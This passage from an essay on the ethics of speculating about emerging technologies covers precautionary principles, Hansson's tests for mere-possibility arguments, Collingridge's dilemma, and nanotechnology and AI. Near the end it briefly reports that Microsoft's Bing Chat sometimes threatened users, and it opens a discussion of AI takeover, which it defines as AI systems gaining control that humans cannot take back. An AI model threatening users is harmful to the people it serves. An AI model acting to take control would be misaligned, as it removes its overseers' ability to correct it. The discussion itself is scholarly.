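The difficulty gets worse when we consider what might happen without the technology. Someone could say that there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that abandoning it would kill everybody, perhaps because a plague will arrive that only molecular machines could stop. This figure has no evidence behind it, but neither did the first one. The expected deaths are now as follows:

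| Source of expected deaths | Halt the technology | Repair the dam |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | 0 | 80,000 |
| The dam | 10,000 | 0 |
| **Total without the plague** | **10,000** | **80,000** |
| The plague | 80,000 | 0 |
| **Total with the plague** | **90,000** | **80,000** |

Repairing the dam is now the option with the lower toll. Halting the technology would again have the lower toll if the plague were less than seven-eighths as likely as the disaster it is compared with. But someone who has made up both probabilities can't know whether the true ratio is below seven-eighths.

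This doesn't refute expected-value reasoning. If we had evidence for one disaster and none for the other, they would not cancel, and we should act on the difference. But we can't tell which choice is more dangerous from the size of a possible disaster alone.

### Hansson's analysis of mere possibility

Hansson (2005) had examined such reasoning before the nanoethics collection appeared, in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, which explains why the usual methods of risk analysis are little help with nanotechnology. Those methods were designed for familiar dangers, such as the accidental explosion of a bomb. Decision theorists speak of "risk" when we know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and of "uncertainty" when we don't know the probabilities well enough. Hansson adds "great uncertainty", in which we may not even know what our options are, what could follow from them, or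 which experts to trust. The debated nanodevices belong in this category because people had described their functions but not their physical form.

In such debates, people often use what Hansson calls mere possibility arguments, which draw a practical conclusion from the bare fact that an action could have certain consequences. They come in a negative form and a positive form:

Negative: Action A can lead to B. B would be bad. Therefore we should not do A.

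Positive: Action A can lead to B. B would be good. Therefore we should do A.

Someone who wants to stop nanotechnology because it might make mind control possible is using the negative form, while someone who wants to fund it because tiny devices might clear blocked arteries is using the positive form. Hansson observes that each side is fully aware of the uncertainty in the other's predictions but plays down the uncertainty in its own.

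The mere possibility of harm can be a good reason not to act. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone says, "Don't, it may be loaded." There is no particular reason to think that it is, but the visitor should obviously put the pistol down. Now suppose someone wants to stop research on nanodevices that deliver drugs to a diseased organ, because the devices may prove toxic after years of use. Hansson finds this argument much less persuasive, since the devices may also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

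The visitor loses nothing of value by putting the pistol down, and nobody can think of a comparable disaster that might result. We also know how a loaded pistol kills. Few decisions about technology are so one-sided. Almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war, any new medicine could have lethal side effects, and terrorists could find an unforeseen use for any new device. We can therefore construct as many mere possibility arguments as we like, for or against nearly anything.

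Hansson warns that this can lead us to consider only the possibilities somebody has already raised, or to pick those that support the view we started with. The danger of a biased selection is greatest when one side of a dispute has more money or passion than the other, because the public may then think all the possibilities point the same way.

Hansson proposes two tests. In one, the test of alternative effects, we ask whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. For example, opponents of nanotechnology feared insect-sized flying robots that could attack people. But armies could also use such robots to gather intelligence, and war might become less likely if rival states knew more about each other. The opponents could reply that terrorists might use the robots too, and their critics could answer that the robots would make it harder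 for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't settle the dispute, but he thinks the test is useful because it makes people examine the assumptions behind their arguments.

In the test of alternative causes, we ask whether an equally serious outcome is just as plausible if we *don't* take the action. Some people objected to nanotechnology because it might widen the gap between those who have it and those who don't. Hansson replies that this could be true of any useful technology, including whatever we would fund instead. The test applies equally to claimed benefits. Nanotechnology might provide cheap desalination, but so might biotechnology, and we have no reason to prefer one without an outline of how either would do it. The test also covers the imagined plague, which might happen without molecular manufacturing.

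Showing that an argument fails a test doesn't prove the opposite conclusion. Hansson says in a note that if the two possibilities are equally urgent, we may only reject the original argument. The plague, for instance, gives us no reason to build molecular factories, and only removes the bare possibility of disaster as a reason not to. The tests are also meant for cases where nobody has better information. When a smoker answers a warning by saying that thousands of things can kill you, the right reply is that about half of smokers die early from smoking, and inventing an opposite possibility doesn't answer evidence like that.

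Scientists can also show that a possibility isn't worth acting on. In 1969 some people feared that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would turn all ordinary water into more of itself and so end life on earth, and some proposed precautions against it. Hansson recounts that its alleged properties were highly implausible to a chemist, and that researchers soon showed it didn't exist. He adds that there was never an obvious reason to single out polywater from the countless other chemical disasters someone could make up.

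The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism can be answered with both evidence and argument. Andrew Wakefield proposed the link in a 1998 article based on falsified data. Scientists have compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no difference in autism rates, though they can't prove that the vaccine has never contributed to autism in any child. No one has suggested a plausible mechanism either. Without one, Hansson says, it is equally possible that skipping ropes or strawberry ice cream cause autism, or that the vaccine protects against it. Physicists also had a direct answer to fears about the Large Hadron Collider, because particles with as much energy or more strike the earth from space all the time.

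Hansson thinks that ethicists can set aside machines that read the whole mind, because nobody seems to have proposed a credible way to record more than a tiny fraction of the brain's activity without destroying the brain. But he considers it reasonable to worry that new brain implants will change patients' personalities. Such changes seem to be rare with present uses of deep-brain stimulation, but they are known side effects of tumour removal and other brain operations. The worry therefore has some basis, even if ethicists don't know how often a new implant will have this effect.

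The polywater case is also a weaker objection to speculative ethics than it may seem. Chemists could dismiss the threat because they had investigated it, which is roughly what Lin and Allhoff wanted for nanotechnology. Hansson's analysis counts much more against people who call for a ban merely because a disaster is possible.

### Catastrophe rules that defeat themselves

A supporter of precaution might accept all this and still say that some disasters are too terrible to weigh against anything. On this view, any chance that an activity will cause human extinction is reason enough to stop it, so there is no need to estimate the chance.

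King and colleagues cited the doomsday argument against Roache. Stich had examined it when scientists were debating recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. He accepted that an experiment with altered bacteria could conceivably produce a germ that destroyed our species, but argued that this possibility justifies a ban only if we also prohibit every other activity with any chance of such a catastrophe. Even artificial pollination would have to stop, since it might one day produce a weed that ruins the world's grain harvest. As an example of the argument, Stich quoted a trade union spokesman who said that if a disaster had "even the smallest possibility of occurring", we must assume that it would occur.

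He compares the argument to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that it is in our interest to believe in God, because if God exists, unbelievers may suffer for ever. But there might instead be a jealous god who damns only Christians. This is very unlikely but not impossible, so we can't use the fear of damnation to decide what to believe. Similarly, a ban on recombinant DNA could lead to catastrophe if the climate changed so quickly that only people who knew how to alter crops could prevent a famine.

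The American philosopher Neil Manson later made a similar objection to precautionary principles. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, explain that Manson found three parts in every version. The damage condition specifies the harm, the knowledge condition specifies how much we must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and the remedy is what we should do in response. In what he calls the catastrophe principle, the harm is catastrophic and the link need only be possible. But the remedy could always lead to catastrophe in the long run too. The principle therefore rules out the precaution it requires.

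Real rules have this problem too. A declaration from a 1994 conference on the seas, quoted in Steve Clarke's *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, held that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety is sufficient to stop an activity. IEET's *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology* applies this strict form of the principle to grey goo. Scientists did not yet know whether the disaster was even theoretically possible, but the principle would still have prohibited research. A ban, however, might leave law-abiding countries without defences against someone who built the machines in secret. Because the strict principle prohibits anything that could possibly lead to disaster, it would prohibit the ban as well.

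The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached much the same conclusion in *Precautions & nature*, calling the principle incoherent in its strongest forms. Defenders have replied that few people hold the version he attacks. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports, they point out that most versions apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. This is a good defence of precaution in general, but judging one danger greater than the other requires some evidence about both, so the argument no longer relies on mere possibility.

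Stich respects a more moderate principle, under which we should not allow an activity to continue unless we know with considerable assurance that its probability of causing disaster is very low. He thinks it has some attraction after so many unexpected disasters caused by technology, but he doesn't endorse it because it ignores the activity's benefits. He also suggests how we might get that assurance. For altered bacteria to cause an epidemic, somebody has to create a dangerous strain, which then has to escape from the laboratory, survive in nature and compete with microbes that are very well adapted to living there. Researchers can test how often bacteria escape and survive. If 1 in 1,000 escapes and 1 in 1,000 of those survives, the chance of an epidemic from any one dangerous bacterium is at most 1 in a million, however likely the other steps are.

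This method lets us put a limit on a danger without knowing everything about it. But it only covers the routes to disaster that someone has thought of, and Stich admits that no data would help much with consequences nobody has imagined. It would also have been hard to apply to grey goo in 2007, since nobody had a self-copying machine whose escape or survival they could test.

### Requiring more than a possibility

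In their chapter of *Nanoethics*, Moor and Weckert, two of the collection's four editors, favoured a precautionary principle that applies only to credible threats. This avoids the worst problems of the catastrophe principle, because neither a jealous god nor a plague made up for the sake of argument is a credible threat.

Roache objected that their precautionary principle ignores some risks that even ordinary cost–benefit analysis would count. Cost–benefit analysis can recommend preparing for a very unlikely outcome if the outcome is bad enough. It would be odd for a precautionary principle to be less cautious in such cases, since people usually turn to the principle because they think cost–benefit analysis isn't cautious enough.

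Whether Roache is right depends on what "credible" means. If it means "reasonably likely", a government that followed the principle would ignore a well-established 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 8 billion people and attend to the dam, where the expected death toll is far lower. But a threat can be unlikely and still credible. A huge asteroid will almost certainly not hit the earth this century, but we know that asteroids have hit it before and what the impact would do. The philosopher David Resnik makes a similar distinction. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recommends reasonable measures against threats that are serious and plausible, and he counts a threat as plausible if scientific arguments, such as an analogy or a precedent, support it. If Moor and Weckert mean credibility in this sense, Roache's objection mostly fails.

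Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, set stricter conditions in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He starts from the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. We can apply the rule without knowing any probabilities, but it can lead to absurdly cautious choices. Suppose one option is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, and another is worth 15 or 5. Under maximin, we would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If things were 99% likely to go well, the first option would be worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.90.

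Gardiner therefore applies the rule only under four conditions, adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. We can't know how likely the outcomes are, or our estimates are extremely insecure.
2. We care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes we can't accept.
4. The outcomes we consider are in some adequate sense realistic.

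Buying insurance fits these conditions well. You pay a small premium to avoid a ruinous loss that does happen to people. Gardiner thinks disputes about climate policy are mostly over whether the conditions hold, for instance over which outcomes are unacceptable, rather than over the rule itself.

Molecular manufacturing in 2007 met the first condition, since nobody could say how likely its outcomes were. It probably failed the second, because its supporters hoped for cures and cheap energy, which sick and poor people would hardly regard as small gains. It met the third if grey goo counts as a possible outcome, which depends on the fourth. But a standard loose enough to count grey goo as realistic may also admit disasters that the technology could have prevented. A ban would then not guarantee an acceptable minimum.

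The first and fourth conditions are compatible, because we can often call an outcome realistic without knowing how likely it is. A doctor who finds a new virus closely related to a deadly one has good reason to take it seriously before anybody can say how many people it will kill, because the doctor knows that a similar virus has killed people, and how. Turner and Hartzell point out a real difficulty in deciding how much evidence to require, which they call the threshold problem. If we require very little, every activity becomes a threat, but if we require a great deal, the principle no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for, and there is no obvious place to set the threshold between the two.

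Other philosophers doubt that Gardiner has found the core of precaution. Mariam Thalos, in *There is no core to precaution* (2009), argues that a few navigational practices match our intuitions about precaution better than his principle does, and that we can't rank these practices from weak to strong. Lara Buchak's *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) shows how we might give worst cases extra weight while still considering other outcomes. That seems closer to how sensible people behave, since most of us insure our houses against unlikely disasters but still accept the small risk of crossing the road.

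People who agree to be cautious can still disagree about what caution requires, because an appeal to precaution doesn't settle whether avoiding the worst outcome matters more than minimising possible regret. The encyclopedia repeats an example of Hansson's in which a lake seems to be dying and we can either add iron acetate or do nothing. The chemical may save the lake, may be unnecessary or may fail, and in every case it will do some harm to animals that drink the water. The worst outcome is to add it and lose the lake anyway, so under maximin we should do nothing. But if we want to minimise how much we could regret our choice, we should add it, because letting the lake die when we could have saved it would be more regrettable than harming the animals for nothing.

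### Investigating a threat and restricting a technology

Much of this dispute is about bans, but Lin and Allhoff asked only for consideration. Manson's account of precautionary principles allows for this difference, since the remedy can range from research into alternatives to stopping the activity. A remedy that imposes little burden and is easy to undo should require less evidence than a more burdensome one.

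Even when opposite possibilities cancel as reasons for a ban, there can still be reason to find out more. In the dam example, once the imagined plague is included, the government does better to leave the technology alone and repair the dam. Now suppose it could also pay for a study that has a 1 in 100 chance of detecting the danger from the technology if the danger is real, and never raises a false alarm. On the original figures, the study would prevent about 800 expected deaths, which is 1% of 80,000. The possibility of the plague makes almost no difference to this result, because the government would halt the technology only in the rare case where the study found that it would kill everyone.

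The figure of 800 is no more reliable than the invented probability it comes from. Anyone could do the same calculation for polywater or many other disasters, and we can't study them all. So to justify an investigation, a proposed disaster also needs some evidence behind it, such as a mechanism that experts can't immediately rule out or a precedent in a similar technology. The study must also have a real prospect of finding something. Chemists could test whether polywater existed, but a conference of ethicists would not have helped answer that question.

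Restrictions need stronger evidence partly because they can do serious harm. Catriona McKinnon defends precautions against catastrophic climate change by comparing the worst that could happen with and without them. The encyclopedia describes her two cases, "Unnecessary Expenditure", in which we waste money that we could have spent on something better, and "Methane Nightmare", in which the earth becomes barely habitable. The comparison favours taking precautions because their worst outcome is so much milder. Someone who wants to ban a medical technology can't assume that the ban's worst outcome would be milder, since it might lead to deaths.

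In many cases, Stich favours giving more weight to causing harm than to doing good, but he shows that this rule has no clear application to a line of research. Suppose the research would save many people and kill a few. If we treat the research as the normal course of events, a ban harms the people the research would have saved. If we treat its absence as normal, the research harms the people it kills. Nobody has established which we should treat as normal, so we can't say which policy does the harm.

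Restrictions can also outlast the reasons for them. In July 1974 researchers voluntarily paused some recombinant DNA experiments, then resumed them with safeguards after a conference the following February. Hansson thinks the evidence since then confirms that they were right to resume, but more than forty years later activists still described genetic modification as a new technology with largely unknown effects. In a worse case, many countries in the early 1980s banned men who have sex with men from ever giving blood, to protect patients from HIV. Better tests later made a short waiting period sufficient, but many countries kept the lifetime ban, which made donors scarcer and may have encouraged prejudice.

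Restricting research can also help people investigate its risks, as the brief pause in DNA research did by giving scientists time to study the danger. A temporary halt may be justified by weaker evidence than a permanent ban, provided people agree in advance what would end it. Waiting for better evidence has a drawback if the technology becomes harder to change in the meantime.

By these standards, molecular manufacturing deserved some investigation in 2007. The National Research Council's committee had found that the technical arguments for it used accepted scientific knowledge, unlike the arguments for polywater. This justified asking engineers to examine whether anyone could build molecular factories and a few ethicists to consider what should follow from the answer, but it didn't justify banning the research or planning an economy in which nobody needed to work.

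## The case for ethics before a technology's design is fixed

Waiting for better evidence makes sense if a technology will be as easy to change next year as it is now. Often it won't be. Once engineers have settled on a design, and factories, laws and habits have adapted to it, a fault they could have corrected on paper may cost billions to put right. This gives defenders of speculative ethics another argument:

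Premise 1: People can change a technology much more cheaply before its makers settle on a design.

Premise 2: Ethicists can identify some of its problems by then.

Premise 3: Their findings can lead the makers to a better design.

Conclusion: Ethicists should study some technologies before the makers settle on a design.

Writers usually cite David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, for the first premise. Collingridge thought the second was false.

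### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge observed that to prevent a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology. They can seldom do both at once. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes his description of the early stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. He called this problem the dilemma of control.

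Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed how cars worked, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today everyone knows about the pollution, but other technologies have grown up around the car, and changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that some groups come to have an interest in keeping a technology as it is. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) finds three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about power is easy to overlook, but an ethicist who foresaw smog in 1908 would still have had to persuade manufacturers to change their cars.

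The dilemma is as good an argument against early ethics as for it, because cars are hard to change now, but people in 1908 knew little about the effects they would have. Collingridge sided with the sceptics. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that people can never justify a decision in advance and should concentrate on finding and correcting their mistakes. He therefore gave up on early prediction and asked how to keep technologies easy to change.

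Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that writers on responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his answers to it. Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open, monitoring old technologies as well as new ones, and choosing projects with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones. Nuclear power stations, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle took years to build and tied up a great deal of capital. Their size could save money if everything went to plan, but made mistakes very expensive to correct.

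Croy objects that flexibility costs money too. Deciding how much to buy requires some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be, which takes the kind of prediction Collingridge had given up on. This is a good objection to paying for flexibility everywhere, but some of Collingridge's advice needs very little foresight. An engineer can see from the plans that a power station will take ten years to build and be almost impossible to alter, without knowing what will go wrong with it.

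Croy thinks prediction is a matter of degree. People in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of petrol cars, because they had lived with cars for most of a century. If he is right, the second premise is true of some technologies but not others.

### What waiting costs

Suppose engineers can fix a possible problem now at a cost of 1, or wait and fix it at a cost of 100 if it appears. If there is a 5% chance that it will appear, waiting costs 5 on average. An early fix that always works costs only 1, so they should make it. But if they know so little about the final design that an early fix would work only one time in ten, it would save 0.5 on average and still cost 1, so they shouldn't make it.

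With these figures, the early fix has to work more than one time in five to save more than it costs. The hundredfold difference in cost doesn't justify an early fix by itself, because if the chance of the problem were below 1%, even a perfect early fix would cost more than it saved on average.

The engineers could also investigate first. Suppose that in a year they will know whether the problem is real and how to fix it, and that the fix will then cost 3. There is only a 5% chance they will need it, so the expected cost is 0.15 plus the cost of the research.

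| What the engineers do | Average cost of fixing the problem before it appears | Average cost of fixing it afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the problem appears | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Fix it now, if the fix always works | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fix it now, if the fix works one time in ten | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Investigate for a year, then fix it if necessary | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 plus research |

Investigating looks best here because the cost of a fix rises slowly. If the technology spread so fast that the fix cost 90 after a year, the engineers would pay 4.5 on average, and the research would have saved them almost nothing. The example also assumes that a late repair puts everything right, so its figure of 100 is far too low for a problem that kills people before anyone notices it.

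### Brey's method for looking ahead

An early fix is more likely to work if someone has correctly forecast the finished product. In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (2012), Philip Brey, a philosopher at the University of Twente, proposed a method for making such forecasts and drawing ethical conclusions from them. He asks ethicists to examine a technology at three levels.

At the technology level, ethicists study the basic techniques, such as those for splitting atomic nuclei. Some problems are already visible at this level, whatever people build later. People knew early on that every form of nuclear energy would leave radioactive waste, and that someone might use the same techniques to make a bomb. At the artifact level, they study what people could make with these techniques, such as reactors and smoke detectors. At the application level, they study particular uses by particular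 people, such as running a power station without regard to the neighbours' worries about noise and pollution.

Each level needs its own sources. Engineers can describe the techniques and how they may develop. For artifacts and applications, ethicists should read existing forecasts and then consult a wider group of experts, including historians, sociologists and marketers. Brey allows them to take ideas from science fiction, provided they check whether the ideas are feasible.

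Next, ethicists compare the forecasts with a list of values to identify possible problems. They have to turn each value into conditions they can check. If privacy means control over who can access information about you, they can ask whether a planned device would give people that control. They then ask how serious and how likely each problem is, and whether solving it would damage something else people value. Finally, they may pass the results to designers, work out who is responsible for what, or advise governments.

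Brey compares this with earlier methods. Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson proposed assessing a technology repeatedly as it develops instead of predicting far ahead. Brey finds their method too vague about how to do this. Palm and Hansson's tests for mere possibility arguments would also be useful here. Other researchers write scenarios in which morality and technology change together, which would help with Hopster's worry that future people may not share our values. Brey objects that such scenarios predict what people will argue about. But the public may overlook a serious problem because the technology is hard to understand, or become angry because of a mistaken belief.

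Brey's method depends on forecasts. In *Ethics of Emerging Technology* (2017), he acknowledges that forecasts of new technologies have often been completely wrong, that they tend to be more reliable over one to five years than over thirty, and that nobody has thoroughly tested the current methods. In the example above, an early fix was worth making if it worked more than one time in five, but nobody knows whether Brey's method would do better than that.

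The method seems most useful when companies are already planning a product. If several firms are developing household robots that store personal information, an ethicist can predict new risks to privacy with some confidence, and the firms can still change the robots. Where forecasting fails, Brey would consider introducing a technology as a social experiment, an approach developed by Ibo van de Poel. People would introduce the technology in small steps, contain the hazards, inform those affected and protect the vulnerable. This would suit household robots but not a machine that might copy itself out of control, because even the first step could be too large.

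### Designing a machine nobody can build

Molecular manufacturing is a harder test for early ethics. The philosopher Steven Umbrello, who calls it atomically precise manufacturing, has proposed building values into its design before anyone knows whether it is feasible. He recommends value sensitive design, a method that began in research on how people interact with computers. In this method, designers identify who has a stake in the technology and which values are involved, study existing practices and people's reactions, and examine how technical features would help or hinder those values.

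Umbrello's main example is a machine that can copy itself and also make other things. It might produce medicines, but also viruses for use as weapons. He suggests building in physical limits on what it can make, since users might get round limits that exist only in software. He recognises that a limit strict enough to prevent biological weapons might also prevent some medicines. He also wants manufacturers to tell users about security weaknesses and dangers to health, and to make the machines widely accessible so that the benefits don't go only to the rich.

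These are sensible aims, and they show that early work can reveal a conflict between values. The more people who have the machine, the more the limits on weapons matter. But an engineer couldn't yet act on the advice, because nobody has a working design, and the design determines whether a machine can make most medicines and yet be physically unable to make a dangerous virus. Drexler also no longer thought self-copying machines necessary, so safeguards for them may concern a design that nobody will choose. A single philosopher's article takes few resources, so it may be worth writing even if it has only a small chance of helping, but that wouldn't justify a large programme of such work.

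### Lazar's four conditions

Lazar's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which also answers the complaints about distraction and hype, describes when anticipation is most worthwhile:

1. The technology is advancing rapidly.
2. Discoveries could come into wide use soon after researchers make them.
3. The possible outcomes range from very bad to very good.
4. People have some means of influencing the outcomes in advance.

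Lazar argues that AI meets all four. The second is the most contentious because, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out, new technologies have often taken years to spread. Lazar replies that the companies doing or funding AI research already control software that everyone uses, and can update it remotely. Google's original method of ranking web pages took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of people, but by 2010 Facebook could apply newly presented research on predicting clicks to 700 million users within months.

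On the fourth condition, he contrasts AI with cloning and nanotechnology. Ethicists can advise on whether scientists should clone an animal but can do little to change the process itself. AI developers, by contrast, make many choices about how a system will behave, and ethicists can try to influence those choices.

Molecular manufacturing in 2007 clearly met only the third condition. A tiny group was working on it with computer models, and there was nothing to put into use and no design for ethicists to influence. Someone could therefore accept much of Nordmann's complaint about nanoethics and still agree with Lazar about AI.

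The first two conditions make waiting more harmful, and the fourth makes an early fix more likely to work. But a technology could meet all four without anyone knowing what to fix. Lazar deals with this by limiting what ethicists try to predict. His examples of predictions that went too far include the fears that the internet would inevitably trap people in echo chambers and that AI-generated content would destroy democracy by itself. He wants ethicists to look for hazards and opportunities, which are particular features of a technology that would make bad or good outcomes more likely in society as it is.

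Large technology companies already have considerable power over the people who use their platforms, and they may gain more if they also supply the AI agents that act for those people. Designers and regulators can try to reduce this hazard, and it may never do much harm. Ethicists should look for opportunities too, since people will use general-purpose systems only for purposes they have thought of. Lazar complains that academic reviewers readily accept speculation about a technology's dangers but are harder on speculation about its uses.

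Hansson's test of alternative effects also applies to hazards. An AI agent might weaken the large platforms by comparing their rivals' prices for its user. To decide whether this effect is more likely than the hazard, an ethicist needs evidence about who will supply the agents and what the suppliers stand to gain. Lazar's approach makes such evidence easier to find because it starts with existing companies.

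He also limits ethicists to the "technological horizon", his term for the futures we can reasonably understand from present technology and institutions. Ethicists who imagine a purely hypothetical system have few facts to constrain them and no means of influencing its design, and imagining a very different society as well multiplies the possibilities further. He therefore recommends studying plausible extensions of today's systems in something like today's society. He thinks even transformative AI is within the horizon, though he acknowledges that experts disagree. The limit is useful, but someone still has to judge which extensions are plausible, and the assumption that society will stay similar becomes less reliable the further ahead ethicists look.

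### Whether anticipation reduced algorithmic discrimination

Lazar cites work on algorithmic discrimination as a success for anticipatory ethics. Researchers showed that careless use of machine learning in decisions about people would produce predictable biases. They proposed remedies and campaigned against systems that nobody could repair. Lazar thinks the harm has been less severe than a reader of their work might have feared, and he gives them much of the credit. His examples are Google's racist labelling of photographs, its early search results for "black girls", and facial recognition that was less accurate for some groups than for others. In each case, he says, people identified the problem early and the companies improved the product.

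But the companies had already released these products. Google's customers could see the labels and the search results, and Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured the accuracy of systems that were already on sale. In these cases, people found a fault soon after release and got a company to correct it, as Collingridge would have recommended. Lazar half acknowledges this when he writes that researchers intervened in advance "or at least early". The cases don't show that ethicists can find faults in a technology that doesn't exist yet.

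It is also unclear how much harm the researchers prevented. If there was less harm than their work suggested, they may have reduced it, or they may have overestimated it. Discrimination in hiring and lending was already illegal in many countries, which gave companies another reason to be careful. Some harm may also have gone unnoticed, since people whom a program rejects for a job seldom learn why. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult a group of people, but that the model still describes members of different groups in subtly different ways. Fixing the most visible faults may lead people to underestimate the rest.

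Comparing companies whose products the researchers tested with similar companies whose products they did not test could show how much the researchers achieved. They quite likely did some good, because they told companies exactly what was wrong and how to measure it. Their work also showed some foresight. Anyone who knew that a program would learn from past decisions, and that people had made those decisions unfairly, could predict trouble before seeing the program. That prediction required knowledge of the data and of society, both of which already existed.

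### Nordmann's preference for learning quickly

Nordmann returned to the subject in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* (2014). He agrees that people should prepare for the unexpected but denies that they need knowledge of the future to do it. He describes an experiment in which physics students tried to drop a ball onto a marked spot while running across a basketball court. They knew that a moving object keeps moving, but many let go directly above the spot and missed. Basketball players get the timing right without thinking about physics.

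Nordmann distinguishes preparing for events that can happen in the world as we know it from trying to anticipate a world that new technologies have transformed. Firefighters train for an aeroplane crashing into a nuclear power station, and learner drivers are taught that a child may follow a ball into the road, because similar things have happened before. The people in a transformed world would have different values as well as different machines, and he considers the idea of anticipating such a world incoherent. He also repeats his earlier charge that judging the future by our values is paternalistic.

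He adds that focusing too much on the future can make people overlook the present. Fracking was an old idea, but it surprised policymakers because they expected the latest science to determine where energy would come from. He says people cope better with surprises when they take little for granted, learn quickly and have institutions that can adapt. He thinks they should study the history of technology, which is full of plans that turned out differently, and monitor the effects of their decisions. As in 2007, he does not object to thought experiments.

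In *A forensics of wishing* (2010), Nordmann objected to treating Collingridge's dilemma as a problem to solve. He thinks anyone who does so is treating the future as something to design. He later called it hubris to suppose that experts can find the right moment to intervene.

Nordmann is right that nobody can identify the perfect moment, but engineers don't need to. In the example of the early fix, they only had to judge whether another year would teach them enough to justify the higher price, which is a common kind of decision. The charge of paternalism is also weak. If ethicists decline to judge a design, future people will still have to live with it, and a company will have chosen it for them. Nordmann's explanation of why policymakers missed fracking is plausible, but he gives no evidence that they would have noticed it if they had thought less about the future.

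His strongest point is that people often need less foresight than they suppose. A hospital can prepare for a computer failure without predicting the cause. The contrast between the known world and a transformed one is less helpful, since most new products fall between the two. A household robot that records conversations is new, but the family and the company that sells it are familiar. Lazar's technological horizon would include the robot, and Nordmann could probably accept preparing for it as long as nobody assumed a scientific breakthrough.

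### When waiting for evidence fails

An institution can learn quickly only if its mistakes show up soon and it can still correct them. When both are true, gathering evidence first is usually better than speculating. Lazar concedes that looking beyond the technological horizon is probably a bad strategy in general. Such speculation seldom leads to a specific recommendation, and better evidence may make it redundant.

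Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can justify delaying substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with a technology, but not process rules, which govern how they go about it. For example, a ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Governments can require AI developers to register their most advanced systems, report serious incidents and let outsiders assess the risks, without first deciding which risks are real. If the fears prove groundless, the companies will have done some unnecessary paperwork. Independent assessments may cost more than paperwork but far less than a mistaken ban, and the information will help with later decisions.

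Without such rules, governments may wait for evidence that companies never produce. In 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, Bing Chat, that sometimes threatened its users. The company corrected the faults but never published a report on what had caused them. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect could help the other side in court.

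Casper and colleagues compare recent calls for more evidence about AI with those that delayed action on tobacco. In 1965 a doctor told Congress that it should do nothing without "reasonably positive evidence", although the US Surgeon General had concluded a year earlier that smoking causes lung cancer. People who delayed after that were ignoring evidence, so the comparison is a reason to distrust industries that keep asking for more proof, but not a reason to act on speculation.

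The first clear evidence of a problem may be a disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times, and because of this record people neglected safety warnings before the tenth launch, in 1986, when the shuttle broke apart and killed the crew. Each success was evidence of the shuttle's safety, but people could learn little from it about a failure that needed unusual conditions. Waiting for more launches was a poor way to learn about a fault that could kill everyone on board, when engineers could have tested the parts on the ground.

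Waiting can distort the evidence. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge saw this in energy planning and called it the hedging circle. Planners expect demand for electricity to grow, so they build more large power stations to be safe. Consumers respond to the extra supply by using more electricity, which seems to confirm the forecast. Someone who waits to see whether the country needed the stations will find that it now needs them because consumption has grown.

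Gathering evidence can depend on speculation, because people have to decide what to look for. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who recount that scientists studying the ozone layer and global warming predicted damage before anyone had detected it. The predictions gave researchers a reason to look for the damage. Similarly, a doctor who has never considered that a brain implant might change a patient's personality is unlikely to ask the family about such changes.

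## Whether AI takeover is still a mere possibility

AI takeover is a scenario in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot take back. In 2007 nobody could have looked for early signs of it, because no existing system could have attempted it. At the time, Nordmann thought even human-level machine intelligence was not credible. AI companies and outside evaluators now publish measurements of what AI systems can do and reports of how they misbehave. We can therefore ask how much of the argument about takeover still rests on what Hansson calls mere possibility.

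### Bostrom's argument in 2006

Nick Bostrom contributed an essay to *Better Humans*, the collection on enhancement that Nordmann criticised. In the passage that Nordmann quotes, Bostrom argues roughly like this:

The first premise is that assuming artificial intelligence is impossible, or thousands of years away, is no more justified than assuming the opposite.

Premise 2: Any picture of the world in 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well be false.

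Conclusion: It is important to consider the possibility that people will build intelligent machines within 50 years.

Nordmann objects that Bostrom infers equal probability from a lack of certainty. He presents the passage as another reversal of the burden of proof. He thinks Bostrom should have sought better information and studied ongoing research instead of asking people to consider the consequences of "something that remains incredible".

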